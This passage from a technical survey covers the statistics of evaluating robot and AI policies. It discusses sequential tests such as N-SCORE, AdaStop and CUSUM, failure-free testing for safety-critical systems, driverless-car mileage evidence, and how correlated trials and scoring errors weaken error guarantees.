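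In the preprint, the advantage of N-SCORE itself is clearest on seven simulated control tasks with continuous rewards. To compare policies trained by two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and DDPG, N-SCORE needed 894 trials and the rival method needed 1,758. However, 820 of the 864 trials saved came from one task, balancing a pendulum, and the figures come from a single sequence of results. The published version of *Beyond Binary Success* replaces these figures in the main text with averages over 1,000 sequences for ranking policies from four algorithms. N-SCORE needed 23% to 29% fewer trials to complete the ranking on five of the seven tasks, but on the pendulum task both methods reached their cap of 500.

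### What the N-SCORE theorem guarantees

Both versions of the paper misstate N-SCORE's guarantee. The printed theorem limits the probability that the new policy is no better, given that the test has declared it better. The proof uses Ville's inequality to limit the probability that the test declares the new policy better when it is no better, then treats this as equivalent to the theorem's statement.

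The share of approved policies that are no better than the old one can be much larger than the test's error limit, which caps the chance of approving any one such policy. Suppose a laboratory tests 100 new policies, of which 10 are real improvements and 90 are exactly as good as the old one. With a 5% error limit and an 80% chance of detecting an improvement, the test approves on average 8 of the real improvements and up to 4.5 of the others. As many as 36% of the approved policies would then be no better than the old one. To limit that share, the tester needs an estimate of how often new policies are real improvements, as in the Bayesian approach.

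### Does partial credit answer the same question?

Partial credit can reverse the ranking of two policies. Suppose a task has eight steps. Policy A completes all of them in 60% of trials and none in the rest, so its average score is 0.60. Policy B always completes seven steps and never the eighth, so its average score is 0.875 but its success rate is zero. With partial credit and the best λ, N-SCORE would take about 18 trials of each policy to show that B is better at a 5% error limit. A pass-or-fail test would soon show that A is better. Both results would be correct, because the first test compares average scores and the second compares success rates.

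The robot data contain no such reversal. In the LBM 1.0 comparisons, both kinds of score favoured the same policy whenever both led to a verdict. On two of the real-robot tasks, cutting an apple and cleaning up litter, only partial credit led to a verdict. The fine-tuned policy got further through those tasks on average, but the tests did not settle whether it finished them more often.

Partial credit can also shorten a test by widening the measured gap between policies. In data from RoboArena, a shared set of real-robot evaluations, the weakest of four policies trailed the others by more than 30 points on average progress, but trailed one of them by only about 20 on pass-or-fail scores. The graded comparisons took 18 trials, and that pass-or-fail comparison took about 80. *Beyond Binary Success* attributes part of the reduction in trials to lower noise, since scores between 0 and 1 vary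 no more than pass-or-fail results with the same average. The rest comes from measuring progress, on which the policies differ more than on pass-or-fail success.

Partial credit helps in choosing between early versions of a policy, when few of them finish the task, even if only finishing counts. The tester can also use the same trials to test both finishing and partial credit, allowing each test half of the permitted error rate. Running both tests at the full rate and reporting whichever reaches a verdict first could nearly double the chance of a wrong verdict.

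### A trained policy or a way of training

These comparisons all concern particular trained policies. The PPO and DDPG results, for instance, came from training one policy per algorithm for each task and running it many times. They show which of those policies was better, but give little evidence about which algorithm tends to produce better ones, because training involves random choices. The computer generates these choices from a starting number called a *seed*, and the same algorithm with a different seed can produce a much better or worse policy.

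More trials of the same policy cannot remove this source of variation. Suppose one training method produces policies with an average success rate of 85% and a standard deviation of 10 points between seeds. If the tester trains s policies and runs each n times, the standard error of the estimated average is

√(0.01/s + 0.1175/(sn)).

A thousand trials of a single policy leave a standard error of 10.1 points, almost all of it due to the training seed. A hundred trials of each of ten policies, trained with different seeds, reduce it to 3.3 points. This requires ten training runs, and training can cost far more than testing.

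Whether to compare policies or training methods depends on the decision. A company about to install one policy on its robots needs to test that policy, and the seed it was trained with no longer matters. A researcher who claims that a new training method is better, or a company that will retrain its robots every month, needs to compare the methods.

In *AdaStop*, Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues (2023) developed a sequential test for comparing training methods. They call an algorithm with its code and settings an *agent*, and the result of training it once a *policy*. Each data point is the average performance of a newly trained policy. They also surveyed papers from a major machine learning conference in 2022. Of the 18 that used a popular set of simulated robot tasks, 11 relied on only three to five training runs.

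In each round of AdaStop, the tester trains every agent a set number of times, such as five, and compares the scores so far. AdaStop uses a *permutation test* to check whether a difference could be luck. If two agents have the same distribution of scores, the agent labels on those scores are arbitrary, so the test shuffles the labels repeatedly and counts how often the resulting difference is as large as the real one.

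There are 126 ways to divide ten scores, five from each of two agents, into two groups of five. With a 5% error limit spread over six rounds, the test can stop after the first round for only one of these divisions, the one where every score from one agent is higher than every score from the other. With three runs each there are only ten divisions, so even a perfect separation would arise by chance 10% of the time, and a permutation test with a 5% limit could never find a difference.

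Mathieu and colleagues tried AdaStop on recorded scores for two algorithms, SAC and TD3, on a simulated running task. With up to five rounds of four training runs, it detected the difference 82% of the time and averaged 12 runs per agent. Fixed-size tests need 15 runs for 80% power. In a larger experiment with four algorithms, AdaStop needed five runs per agent to separate SAC from the other three on this task. The comparisons that used all 30 permitted runs were those in which AdaStop found no difference. It reports such agents as equal, but, as with the carrot task, it may have missed a real difference.

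When there are more than two agents, AdaStop limits the *family-wise error*, the probability of finding even one false difference among all the comparisons. It first tests the largest difference between any two agents against a threshold based on the largest differences that shuffling produces across all pairs. If the difference exceeds the threshold, AdaStop removes that pair and tests the next largest difference against a new threshold based only on the remaining pairs. This is usually less strict than dividing the error limit equally among the comparisons.

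However, AdaStop's exact guarantee applies only when two agents have identical distributions of scores, while the tester wants to compare averages. Two agents can have the same average but different distributions, for example if one is steady and the other is usually poor but occasionally excellent. Mathieu and colleagues simulated a case like this with the error limit set at 5%, and AdaStop wrongly found a difference up to 20% of the time. For averages, the guarantee is only approximate, though the approximation improves with more runs.

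N-SCORE could close this gap if each score came from a newly trained policy and lay between known limits, because its guarantee is about averages. But it would often need more training runs than AdaStop. If one agent beat the other by 0.3 every time, N-SCORE's product would take at least 12 runs of each agent to reach 20, even at λ = 1. AdaStop could stop after five runs of each, because its permutation test does not compare the difference in scores with the full range of possible scores.

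### Finding the best of many

A tester with several trained policies can compare every pair, using each policy's trials in all of its comparisons. Four policies form six pairs. Dividing a 5% error limit equally among the six raises the threshold of an evidence process from 20 to 120. The expected number of trials grows with the logarithm of the threshold, so it rises by about 60%. With ten policies, which form 45 pairs, it rises by about 127%.

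Sequential testing saves many trials because the tester can drop a policy once all its comparisons are settled. In the RoboArena data, N-SCORE ranked all four policies using about 1,420 of the 2,564 recorded trials. The weakest policy needed 18 trials, and the two that took longest to tell apart needed 503 each.

A tester who only wants the best policy can stop sooner, because the order of the others doesn't matter. *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* gives a rule for this case. The tester computes a confidence sequence for each of m policies, each with an error limit of α/m, and drops a policy when the upper end of its interval falls below the lower end of any other policy's interval. The test stops when one policy is left. With probability at least 1 − α, the rule never drops the best policy, however often the tester checks the results.

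The method estimates every policy's value from trials of a different policy. It weights each recorded reward by how much more or less likely the candidate was to take the recorded action, so the tester must know the probabilities with which the original policy chose its actions. One set of trials then serves all the candidates. If the weights stay bounded and a single policy is best, the number of trials needed grows at most in proportion to

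[ln m + ln ln(1/Δ)]/Δ²,

where Δ is the gap in average reward between the best policy and the second best. Going from 10 candidates to 100 at most doubles this figure. If two policies tie for first place, both usually remain candidates forever. The paper notes that the rule could be changed to accept any policy within a chosen distance of the best, which would give the test an indifference region.

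The same elimination rule works when the tester runs every policy directly, but waiting for separate intervals to stop overlapping is inefficient. For two independent policies with equally variable results, it takes about twice as many trials as testing the difference between them. But separate intervals remain valid for whichever policy the tester selects, because all m intervals hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − α. The winner's raw average, by contrast, tends to be too high, because a policy is more likely to come first if it has been lucky.

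## Very reliable policies: testing without failures, then monitoring after adoption

A robot that drops one load of dishes in ten is a nuisance, but a reactor shutdown system or a driverless car has to fail far less often. Testers often use a very simple rule for such systems, accepting them only if they complete a very large number of trials without a failure. For the rarest failures, much of the evidence arrives only after the policy is in use, so testers also need a rule for withdrawing it.

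### Accepting only a perfect record

The *failure-free test* accepts a policy after n straight rewards and rejects it at the first punishment. A policy passes with probability p^n, so the limit on wrong acceptance requires p0^n ≤ α, or

n ≥ ln α / ln p0.

Ruling out a success rate of 99% or worse at α = 0.05 takes 299 trials without a failure (the formula gives 298.07, rounded up). Ruling out 99.9% takes 2,995 trials, and ruling out 99.99% takes 29,956. Because ln 0.05 is close to −3, the number of trials is about three divided by the failure rate to be ruled out. In a test of that length, a policy with exactly that failure rate would fail about three times on average, so it would have about a 5% chance of not failing at all.

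No rule can accept sooner without breaking the limit or using random numbers. A policy with p = 0.99 produces 298 straight rewards slightly more than 5% of the time, so a rule that accepts it then is too lenient. The test also rejects bad policies quickly, taking 95 trials on average when p = 0.99.

The weakness of this test is that it can reject good policies. A policy that succeeds 99.9% of the time fails a tenth as often as the 99% standard allows, yet it has a 26% chance of at least one punishment in 299 trials. To pass 95% of the time, a policy would need a failure rate of about one in 5,800, 58 times lower than the standard allows. In the running example, 11 straight rewards would rule out a success rate of 80%, but a policy with p = 0.90 would fail that test 69% of the time.

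Allowing a punishment or two, with the number fixed in advance, makes the test longer and much fairer to good policies. These designs all limit wrong acceptance at p = 0.99 to 5%:

| Punishments allowed | Trials needed | Wrong rejection at p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 26% |
| 1 | 473 | 8.2% |
| 2 | 628 | 2.6% |

The test in the last row is usually better on statistical grounds. Safety regulators often can't use it, because they will not license a system with a known fault, however good its overall record. The developer has to fix the fault, and the tester then has to decide how much of the test to repeat.

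### How much more testing a failure demands

A tester who repairs the policy after a failure and starts again from zero gives it another chance to pass by luck. If the tester allows three attempts at the 299-trial test and the repairs change nothing, a policy with p = 0.99 has a 14% chance of passing, instead of 5% with one attempt. With 20 attempts the chance is 64%. With no limit on attempts, the policy is certain to pass eventually, after about 1,900 trials on average by the run formula. To allow three attempts and keep the overall error at 5%, the tester must require 406 straight rewards in each.

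Littlewood and Wright (1997) took up this problem in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, after one of them joined discussions about the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The design target was at most one failure per 1,000 demands, where a demand is a set of sensor readings that calls for a shutdown. The utility had a simulator that could generate realistic demands, and 4,603 of them without a failure would establish the target with 99% confidence. If the software failed, one proposal was to fix it, treat it as new and repeat the same test. This would discard the successes before the failure, which is cautious, but it would also discard the failure itself, and an early failure is evidence that the software is poor.

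Their alternative keeps a running total. They start from a uniform prior, which treats every failure probability between 0 and 1 as equally plausible, and update it with all the results so far. After n demands without a failure, the probability that the true failure rate is below 0.001 is 1 − 0.999^(n+1), which reaches 99% at n = 4,602. With one failure the total must reach 6,635, wherever in the sequence the failure came. The length of the second test therefore depends on when the first one ended:

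- If the first demand fails, the repaired software needs 6,634 more demands without a failure.
- If the 1,000th fails, it needs 5,635.
- If the 2,033rd fails, it needs 4,602, the same as the original test.
- If the 4,602nd fails, it needs only 2,033.

Starting again from zero is therefore too lenient after an early failure and stricter than this calculation requires after a late one. If the software fails at demand 1,200, it needs another 5,435 demands (the paper misprints this as 5,335). If it fails again 2,500 demands later, the required total rises to 8,402, which leaves 4,702 more.

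Littlewood and Wright were still not satisfied, because a 99% chance that the failure rate is below 0.001 leaves open how bad it might be in the remaining 1%. An operator cares more about whether the system will get through the coming year. Their second rule therefore requires a high probability of no failures in the next n₀ demands. With the uniform prior and a clean record, this probability is (n + 1)/(n + 1 + n₀), so 4,602 clean demands give a 99% chance of surviving the next 46. The two rules start at the same point and then diverge:

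| Failures so far | Total demands, failure rate below 0.001 | Total demands, next 46 without failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 4,602 |
| 1 | 6,635 | 9,229 |
| 2 | 8,402 | 13,855 |
| 3 | 10,041 | 18,481 |
| 5 | 13,104 | 27,734 |

Under the prediction rule, each failure adds about 4,627 demands to the total. Even software that fails on the last demand of its first test needs a second test slightly longer than the first. Littlewood and Wright prefer this rule because they think a failed test should always count against the system.

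Another reason to prefer the prediction rule is that the first rule inflates the error by checking a p-value repeatedly. Apart from a difference of one demand, the first rule accepts as soon as an ordinary p-value falls to 1%. Suppose a piece of software has a failure rate of exactly 0.001, and repairs never change it. Under the first rule, its chance of passing is 1% if the tester allows no failures, about 2% with up to two failures and about 3% with up to five, and it keeps rising as more are allowed. Under the prediction rule, the same software has only about a 1.05% chance of ever passing.

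Both rules assume that a repair neither helps nor harms. Littlewood and Wright argue that a successful fix should earn no credit because a single fault may account for very little of the total failure rate. They admit that their model does not cover the possibility that a fix introduces a new and worse fault, and the earlier record puts no limit on how bad that fault could be. This matters even more for a learned policy, because retraining it to remove one failure may alter its behaviour everywhere, whereas a programmer can often correct one line of code.

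In the reactor tests, it was convenient to run demands in batches, such as all the pipe breaks together. Because batching makes the order non-random, the tester must finish the planned number of demands before counting failures. One failure in the first 4,602 demands then leads to a second test of 2,033 demands, and a further failure in that test leads to a third test of 1,767.

### When the test needs millions of trials

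A few thousand simulated shutdowns are affordable. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, applied the failure-free formula to self-driving cars, treating each mile as a trial. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Showing with 95% confidence that a self-driving car does no worse would take

ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

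without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years.

Estimating the death rate to within 20% takes longer still, because a tester must observe about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths. At the human rate, that means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. If the cars' death rate is 20% below the human one, a test needs about 5 billion miles to have roughly an even chance of showing that they are better. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before release, at least for deaths and injuries. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles would be enough for them under the optimistic assumption of a perfect record.

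Their calculation treats the car as a complete unknown. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, asked how much driving it would take to confirm a belief that engineers already had good reason to hold, for instance because they had verified a simple backup system that brings the car to a safe stop. Suppose that an assessor is 90% sure that the car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers, and has no opinion about the other 10%. The cautious choice is to put that 10% at a death rate just above the human one, where a bad car is hardest to detect. The odds on the car being safe then start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1 for 95% confidence. Each mile without a death multiplies them by about 1 + 1.08 × 10⁻⁸, so the car needs

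ln(19/9) / (1.08 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 69 million miles.

An assessor who starts only 10% sure needs 476 million miles, well above RAND's figure. One who starts 95% sure needs none, so how far the reduction in testing is justified depends on the evidence for that initial belief.

A single death can wipe out the advantage of the prior belief. The assessor's 90% might refer to an almost perfect car, and Zhao and colleagues allow for death rates as low as one per 10¹⁵ miles. Such a car would practically never have a fatal crash, so a death counts heavily against that hypothesis. Under their formula, one death raises the total needed to support the original claim from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The classical calculation, which uses no prior belief, would require about 435 million miles after one death.

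The same framework partly solves the problem of repairs. If the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, and the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, all those miles carry over and the new version needs none of its own. At 99% certainty it needs another 19 million miles, and at 80% about 170 million, which is more than the old version needed from the start. Zhao and colleagues explain that the assessor began with a strong belief in the old version's design, but has only the weaker belief that the new version is probably no worse.

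Ten years after the RAND report, Waymo has come close to the report's headline number. The company, which runs a driverless taxi service in several American cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Its cars had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than the human benchmark for the same areas, or about three where human drivers would have had 58. Chance alone can't explain the gap, because the upper end of a 95% interval for a count of three is 8.8, still 85% below the benchmark.

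These figures do not settle the question about deaths, because Waymo counts deaths and serious injuries together. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over that distance. The benchmark also covers city streets rather than all American roads. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts see the cars' restriction to pre-mapped urban roads as a limit of the data.

Researchers have made progress mainly by measuring more common outcomes. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Kusano and colleagues (2025) chose injuries, airbag deployments and suspected serious injuries partly because 56.7 million miles were enough to test them. An independent study supports the direction of their results. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, published by the American road-safety institute IIHS, reports that Waymo's rate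 of crashes serious enough to report to the police was 68% below that of human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles.

Most of this evidence came from cars that were already carrying passengers. Kalra and Paddock had predicted that some uncertainty would remain at release and called for regulations designed to change with the technology. A policy adopted on incomplete evidence needs a rule for taking it out of service.

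### Mirrored rules for withdrawal

Kuang and Leung obtain withdrawal rules by exchanging rewards and punishments in their two adoption rules. Under one, the operator withdraws the policy after m′ punishments in total, and under the other only after m′ punishments in a row. Their main example is an airline deciding whether a newly introduced aircraft model should stay in service. They match the rules to the stakes as follows:

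| Type of use | Adopt after | Withdraw after |
|---|---|---|
| Mission-critical | m rewards in a row | m′ punishments in total |
| Intermediate, level 2 | m rewards in a row | m′ punishments in a row |
| Intermediate, level 1 | m rewards in total | m′ punishments in total |
| Ordinary | m rewards in total | m′ punishments in a row |

Mission-critical uses thus get the harder route in and the easier route out. Exchanging p and q in the earlier waiting-time formulas gives the average number of trials before withdrawal, m′/q for a total and (1 − q^m′)/(p·q^m′) for a run. With m′ = 3 the two rules behave very differently:

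| Failure rate q | Three punishments in total | Three punishments in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 30 | 1,110 |
| 0.01 | 300 | 1,010,100 |
| 0.001 | 3,000 | About 1 billion |

Waiting for punishments in a row works only when a policy has collapsed. If the failure rate rises from one in 1,000 to one in 100, the operator will wait a million trials on average, and the policy will fail about 10,000 times in that period. That might be too many failures to ignore even for an ordinary use such as a translation program, an example Kuang and Leung mention.

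A lifetime total has the opposite fault. Punishments never leave the count, so the rule eventually withdraws every policy with q above 0. A policy that fails once in 1,000 trials on average has an 8% chance of reaching its third punishment within 1,000 trials and a 99.7% chance within 10,000, even if its failure rate stays constant. Raising m′ postpones this but delays justified withdrawals by the same factor. Whatever the value of m′, a policy with q = 0.001 lasts only ten times as long on average as one with q = 0.01.

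Combining the adoption and withdrawal rules does not fix either fault. In the mission-critical pairing, the operator adopts a policy after 299 rewards in a row and withdraws it after three punishments in total. On average, a policy with q = 0.01 passes after about 1,900 trials and then stays in service for 300, while one with q = 0.001 passes after about 350 and stays for 3,000. The operator eventually adopts and then withdraws both. A useful monitor should react to punishments that come close together and ignore those that are long past.

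### The cumulative-sum test

The standard remedy is the *cumulative-sum test*, or CUSUM, which the British statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for factory inspection. For pass-or-fail trials it uses the same kind of score as the SPRT, this time measuring the evidence that the failure rate has risen from an acceptable level q0 to an unacceptable one q1. The difference is that the score never falls below zero:

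S_n = max(0, S_(n−1) + w_n).

For a rise from q0 = 0.001 to q1 = 0.01, the step w_n is ln(0.01/0.001) = 2.303 after a punishment and ln(0.99/0.999) = −0.00905 after a reward. The operator raises the alarm when S_n reaches a threshold h.

The floor at zero is essential because it prevents a long good record from offsetting later failures. Without it, 10,000 straight rewards would lower the score by 90, and a policy that then deteriorated could fail 39 times in a row before the score returned to zero.

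Since one punishment outweighs about 254 rewards, the operator can do the arithmetic in whole numbers by adding 254 for each punishment and subtracting 1 for each reward, with a minimum of zero. A threshold of 508 corresponds to h = 4.6. In the following example, every trial not listed ends in a reward:

| Trial with a punishment | Score before | Score after | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0 | 254 | Continue |
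| 1,000 | 0 | 254 | Continue |
| 1,100 | 155 | 409 | Continue |
| 1,250 | 260 | 514 | Alarm |

The score no longer reflects the first punishment when the second occurs. The next two are close enough together for their effects on the score to add up, and the alarm follows at trial 1,250. A lifetime limit of three punishments would have withdrawn the policy at trial 1,100.

Two averages describe the test. The *false-alarm interval* is the average number of trials before an alarm when the failure rate is still acceptable, and the *detection delay* is the average number after it has risen. Both follow from the same equation. If L(s) is the expected number of trials until the alarm when the score is s, then

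L(s) = 1 + q·L(s + 254) + p·L(max(0, s − 1)),

where L is zero at or above the threshold. For a threshold of 508, solving this from a score of zero gives

L(0) = 2/q + p / (q·[1 − p^254·(1 + 253q)]).

With q = 0.001 the result is about 37,400 trials, and with q = 0.01 it is 337. The delay assumes that the score is at zero when the failure rate rises, which is the slowest case. The next table sets the test beside the mirrored rules, with a stricter threshold for comparison:

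| Rule | False-alarm interval, q = 0.001 | Detection delay, q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Three punishments in total | 3,000 | 300 |
| Three punishments in a row | About 1 billion | About 1 million |
| CUSUM, threshold 508 | 37,400 | 337 |
| CUSUM, threshold 762 | 328,000 | 487 |

Compared with the three-punishment total, the first CUSUM detects the deterioration about 12% later but raises false alarms only about a twelfth as often. Raising the threshold by 254 cuts the false-alarm rate by almost another factor of nine and adds 150 trials to the delay. As in the SPRT, the delay is close to h/D, with D = 0.0141 for these two failure rates. The delay therefore grows in proportion to the threshold, while the interval between false alarms grows roughly exponentially.

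The operator designs the test to detect one particular rise in the failure rate, but it responds to others too. With the threshold at 508, a policy whose failure rate jumps to 10% triggers the alarm after 29 trials on average, compared with 1,110 under the three-in-a-row rule. A smaller rise, to 0.3%, takes about 2,500 trials to detect. An operator who worries most about slow decline should choose a lower q1, which makes each penalty smaller and lets more penalties accumulate before their effect on the score wears off.

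The choice of threshold depends on the consequences of a false alarm. An operator may accept one false alarm every 37,400 trials if each leads only to an afternoon of inspection. If each one grounds a fleet, the operator may prefer the higher threshold, even though about one and a half more failures will then occur before each justified alarm.

The monitor's main limitation, whatever the threshold, is that it can detect deterioration only through failures. At the lower threshold, a deteriorated policy fails 3.4 times on average before the alarm. That does little harm when a failure is a dropped dish. But if the death rate of a driverless car fleet rose to ten times the 2013 human rate, the same design would raise the alarm only after about 31 million miles and three or four deaths. Operators of dangerous systems therefore do better to monitor a more common and less harmful event. Airbags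 deploy in about 0.29 Waymo crashes per million miles, and a CUSUM on those crashes would detect a tenfold rise after about 1.2 million miles on average. This would protect against deaths only if whatever made fatal crashes more likely also caused more airbag crashes.

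## When trials are not independent or the test is unlike real use

Nearly all the error probabilities calculated so far assume that trials are independent, that the success rate stays fixed during the test, that the scorer makes no mistakes and that the test resembles real use. Robot trials often break the first of these. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, lists shared setups, shared operators and continuous operation as reasons why results may be correlated. A stopping rule still gives a verdict when an assumption fails, but its stated error limits no longer hold, and running more trials helps with only some of the problems:

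| Problem | Do the results reveal it? | Do more trials cure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated starting conditions | Yes, if success varies between conditions by more than chance | Only trials from new conditions |
| Streaks | Yes, in the order of the results | Yes, if the streaks are short |
| Scoring errors | No | No |
| A change during the test | Often, if early and late results differ | No |
| Test conditions unlike real use | No | No |

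### Repeated starting conditions

Snyder and colleagues assume that every trial draws its starting condition at random. But in their towel-folding experiment, they chose five starting conditions and ran each policy ten times from each. If a policy cannot handle a towel that starts in one position, all ten trials from that position may fail, and we would learn little more about other positions from those ten failures than from one.

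Let ρ be the correlation between two trials that share a starting condition, and suppose that trials from different conditions are independent. Each result has variance pq, and each pair from the same condition has covariance ρpq. With k trials per condition, every trial has k − 1 partners, so the total number of rewards in n trials has variance

npq + n(k − 1)ρpq = npq[1 + (k − 1)ρ].

This is 1 + (k − 1)ρ times the variance for independent trials. The observed success rate is therefore only as precise as it would be with

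**n/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)**

independent trials, a number that statisticians call the *effective sample size*. With n = 50, k = 10 and ρ = 0.3 it is 50/3.7, or about 14. Further repeats hardly help. As k grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of conditions divided by ρ, so even a million trials from the same five conditions would be worth fewer than 17 independent ones.

In the running example, the tester might collect the 109 trials in groups of ten, with each group run under a single condition and ρ = 0.3 as before. The chance of wrongly accepting the policy then rises from 9.9% to about 26%, and the chance of wrongly rejecting it rises from 4.3% to about 17%.

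The repeats do not reduce precision if the tester only wants to know how the policy performs from those five conditions. Differences between conditions are then not sampling error, and the 50 trials are as precise as about 50/(1 − ρ), or 71, independent trials. Some benchmarks use fixed starting conditions, so they measure performance only from those conditions. *Gated Recursive Self-Improvement for Robot Policies* (2026) reports results both from the 50 standard starting states of each benchmark task and from 1,000 newly sampled configurations that were not used to train or choose the policy.

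The tester can check for clustering by comparing success rates across conditions. Suppose the five conditions produce 10, 10, 9, 7 and 4 rewards in ten trials each. The overall rate is 80%, but if all five conditions were equally hard, counts this uneven would arise by chance only about 0.3% of the time. The standard estimate of ρ from these counts is 0.31, although an estimate from five conditions is very rough.

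Correlations of this size and larger are common in tests of AI agents. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) asked an agent each question up to 64 times and measured ρ for trials of the same question. It ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a set of tasks that need reasoning and tools, and from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, which tests answers that draw on several documents. They regard a high ρ as a good sign because it means the agent behaves consistently. It also means that repeating a question adds little information about how the agent will do on new ones.

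One formula in the paper calculates the standard error by dividing by the total number of trials, as if they were all independent. With 50 questions asked 64 times each, as in the FRAMES experiment, and ρ = 0.6, this makes the standard error about six times too small for a claim about new questions. A later formula correctly separates the two sources of variation. It shows that, for a fixed number of trials, the tester should use as many questions as possible. In the paper's example, 100 questions asked four times each give a standard error 68% lower than ten questions asked 40 times each.

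Even a weak correlation within groups matters if the groups are large. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) discusses safety tests whose prompts come from a small number of templates. With 25 prompts per template and a within-template correlation of ρ = 0.1, the effective sample size is only 29% of the number of prompts. According to the paper, using this smaller number in a binomial formula gives only an approximation, and it is better to model how the failure rate varies between templates.

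The simplest remedy is to draw a new starting condition at random for every trial. The results are then independent, and p is the average success rate over all conditions, however much they differ in difficulty, so all the earlier rules still apply. In their carrot experiment, Snyder and colleagues picked the carrot's position at random before each trial. The claim determines what the tester must vary. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* points out that for a claim about unfamiliar objects, the number of objects matters rather than the number of trials.

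Some repetition makes sense if new conditions are expensive to set up. If a setup costs s times as much as a trial, the cheapest design runs about

k = √(s(1 − ρ)/ρ)

trials per condition. With s = 5 and ρ = 0.3, this is 3.4. Three trials per condition cost 29% less than one, and 23% less than ten, for the same precision. The tester can then treat the average result from each condition as a single graded score and apply an evidence process to those scores, which are independent if the tester draws the conditions at random.

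It helps to compare two policies from the same starting condition, because a hard condition then affects both. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* states that 57 matched pairs are enough to detect a difference of 20 percentage points at conventional error rates, which is fewer than unmatched trials would require. If the claim is about new conditions, each pair should still have its own starting condition.

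### Streaks

Under *Markov dependence*, the chance of a reward depends on the previous result. Kuang and Leung leave this case to future work. Suppose the long-run success rate is 0.8 and a reward follows a reward with probability 0.9. Then a reward must follow a punishment with probability 0.4, since 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.8. A robot might behave like this if a dropped plate stays in its way during the next trial.

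Dependence between trials most affects rules that wait for consecutive rewards. Once a reward has arrived, it grows into a run of ten with probability 0.9⁹ = 0.39, compared with 0.8⁹ = 0.13 if trials were independent. The expected wait for ten in a row falls from 42 trials under independence to 21. Such a run is therefore weaker evidence of high reliability, because it reflects the policy's tendency to succeed in streaks as much as its success rate.

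Correlation between trials also makes counting rules less reliable. The correlation between neighbouring trials is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, and it halves with each further step. Summed over the trials on both sides, these correlations multiply the variance of the success count by about 1 + 2(0.5 + 0.25 + …) = 3. The 109 trials then give only as much information as about 36 independent ones, and the fixed-size test wrongly accepts almost a quarter of policies with a success rate of 80%. The SPRT does worse, because a streak can push the score past a threshold before later results correct it. At the same correlation, its wrong acceptance rate rises from 9.7% to about 35%, and its wrong rejection rate from 3.9% to about 18%.

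More trials help here because the correlation fades. Moving both SPRT thresholds three times as far from zero brings the errors back within their limits and makes the test about three times as long. Choosing how far to move them requires an estimate of the correlation, which the tester can get from earlier tests of similar policies. An evidence process alone does not solve the problem. Its guarantee requires the expected score to stay at or below p0 whatever the earlier results, and here the chance of a reward rises to 0.9 after each reward.

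A plot of results in the order they arrived often makes long streaks visible. The *runs test* checks them formally by counting unbroken stretches of identical results. If r rewards and s punishments come in random order, the expected number of stretches is

1 + 2rs/(r + s).

With 80 rewards and 20 punishments, the expected number of runs is 33, with a standard deviation of 3.2. The streaky policy above would produce only about 17. But the test needs a reasonable number of punishments. If there are only two in 20 trials, they will be next to each other 10% of the time by chance, and if there are none, the test can't be used.

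Resetting the robot, its workspace and any software memory between trials removes many causes of streaks. Some tests avoid resets because real work does not have them. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for industrial robots, each job starts in the state the previous one left. The paper therefore recommends treating a whole run of jobs as the statistical unit, or modelling the dependence within it, including in sequential tests. It adds that standard corrections for clustering can be unreliable when there are few runs. Nobody had yet compared policies on the benchmark's seven tasks, so the number of runs needed to tell two policies apart was unknown.

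### Scoring errors

Suppose that the scorer, whether a person, a sensor or another AI model, marks 5% of successes as failures and 5% of failures as successes. The reported success rate is then

0.95p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.05 + 0.9p,

so true rates of 0.80 and 0.90 appear as 0.77 and 0.86. Under the 109-trial rule, wrong rejection jumps from 4.3% to about 36%, while wrong acceptance falls to about 2%. A lenient scorer causes the opposite problem. If it recognises every success but also passes a quarter of failures, a policy with p = 0.80 appears to succeed 85% of the time and passes 53% of tests.

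If errors in the reported results occur independently, the results look exactly like independent trials of a policy with a different success rate, so you can't detect the errors from the results alone. Extra trials only measure that wrong rate more precisely.

The tester has to audit a random sample of scores by a more reliable method, such as having a person review the video. The sample should include both reported rewards and reported punishments, since the two can have very different error rates. For a policy with p = 0.90 and 5% errors each way, only 0.6% of reported rewards are wrong, but 32% of reported punishments are. Checking rewards alone would miss almost the whole problem. The corrected success rate is the share of trials that are reported rewards and survive the audit, plus the share that are reported punishments and turn out to be rewards:

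0.86 × 0.994 + 0.14 × 0.32 = 0.90.

If the audit establishes the error rates before the test, the tester can use 0.77 and 0.86 in the SPRT instead of 0.80 and 0.90. This restores the error limits, but the smaller gap raises the expected number of trials from about 54 to 78 for the better policy and 82 for the worse one, ignoring overshoot. If the audit's estimates of the error rates are uncertain, more trials cannot remove the resulting uncertainty in the verdict.

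Asking an AI scorer to mark the same trial again is a poor substitute for an audit, because the scorer tends to repeat its mistakes. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) collected ten ratings of each item in the VerifyBench benchmark from language models. Across 21 combinations of model and instructions, the ten ratings were equivalent to only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. The formula for repeated starting conditions also applies here, so even unlimited ratings would be equivalent to at most 1/ρ independent ones.

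### Changes during the test

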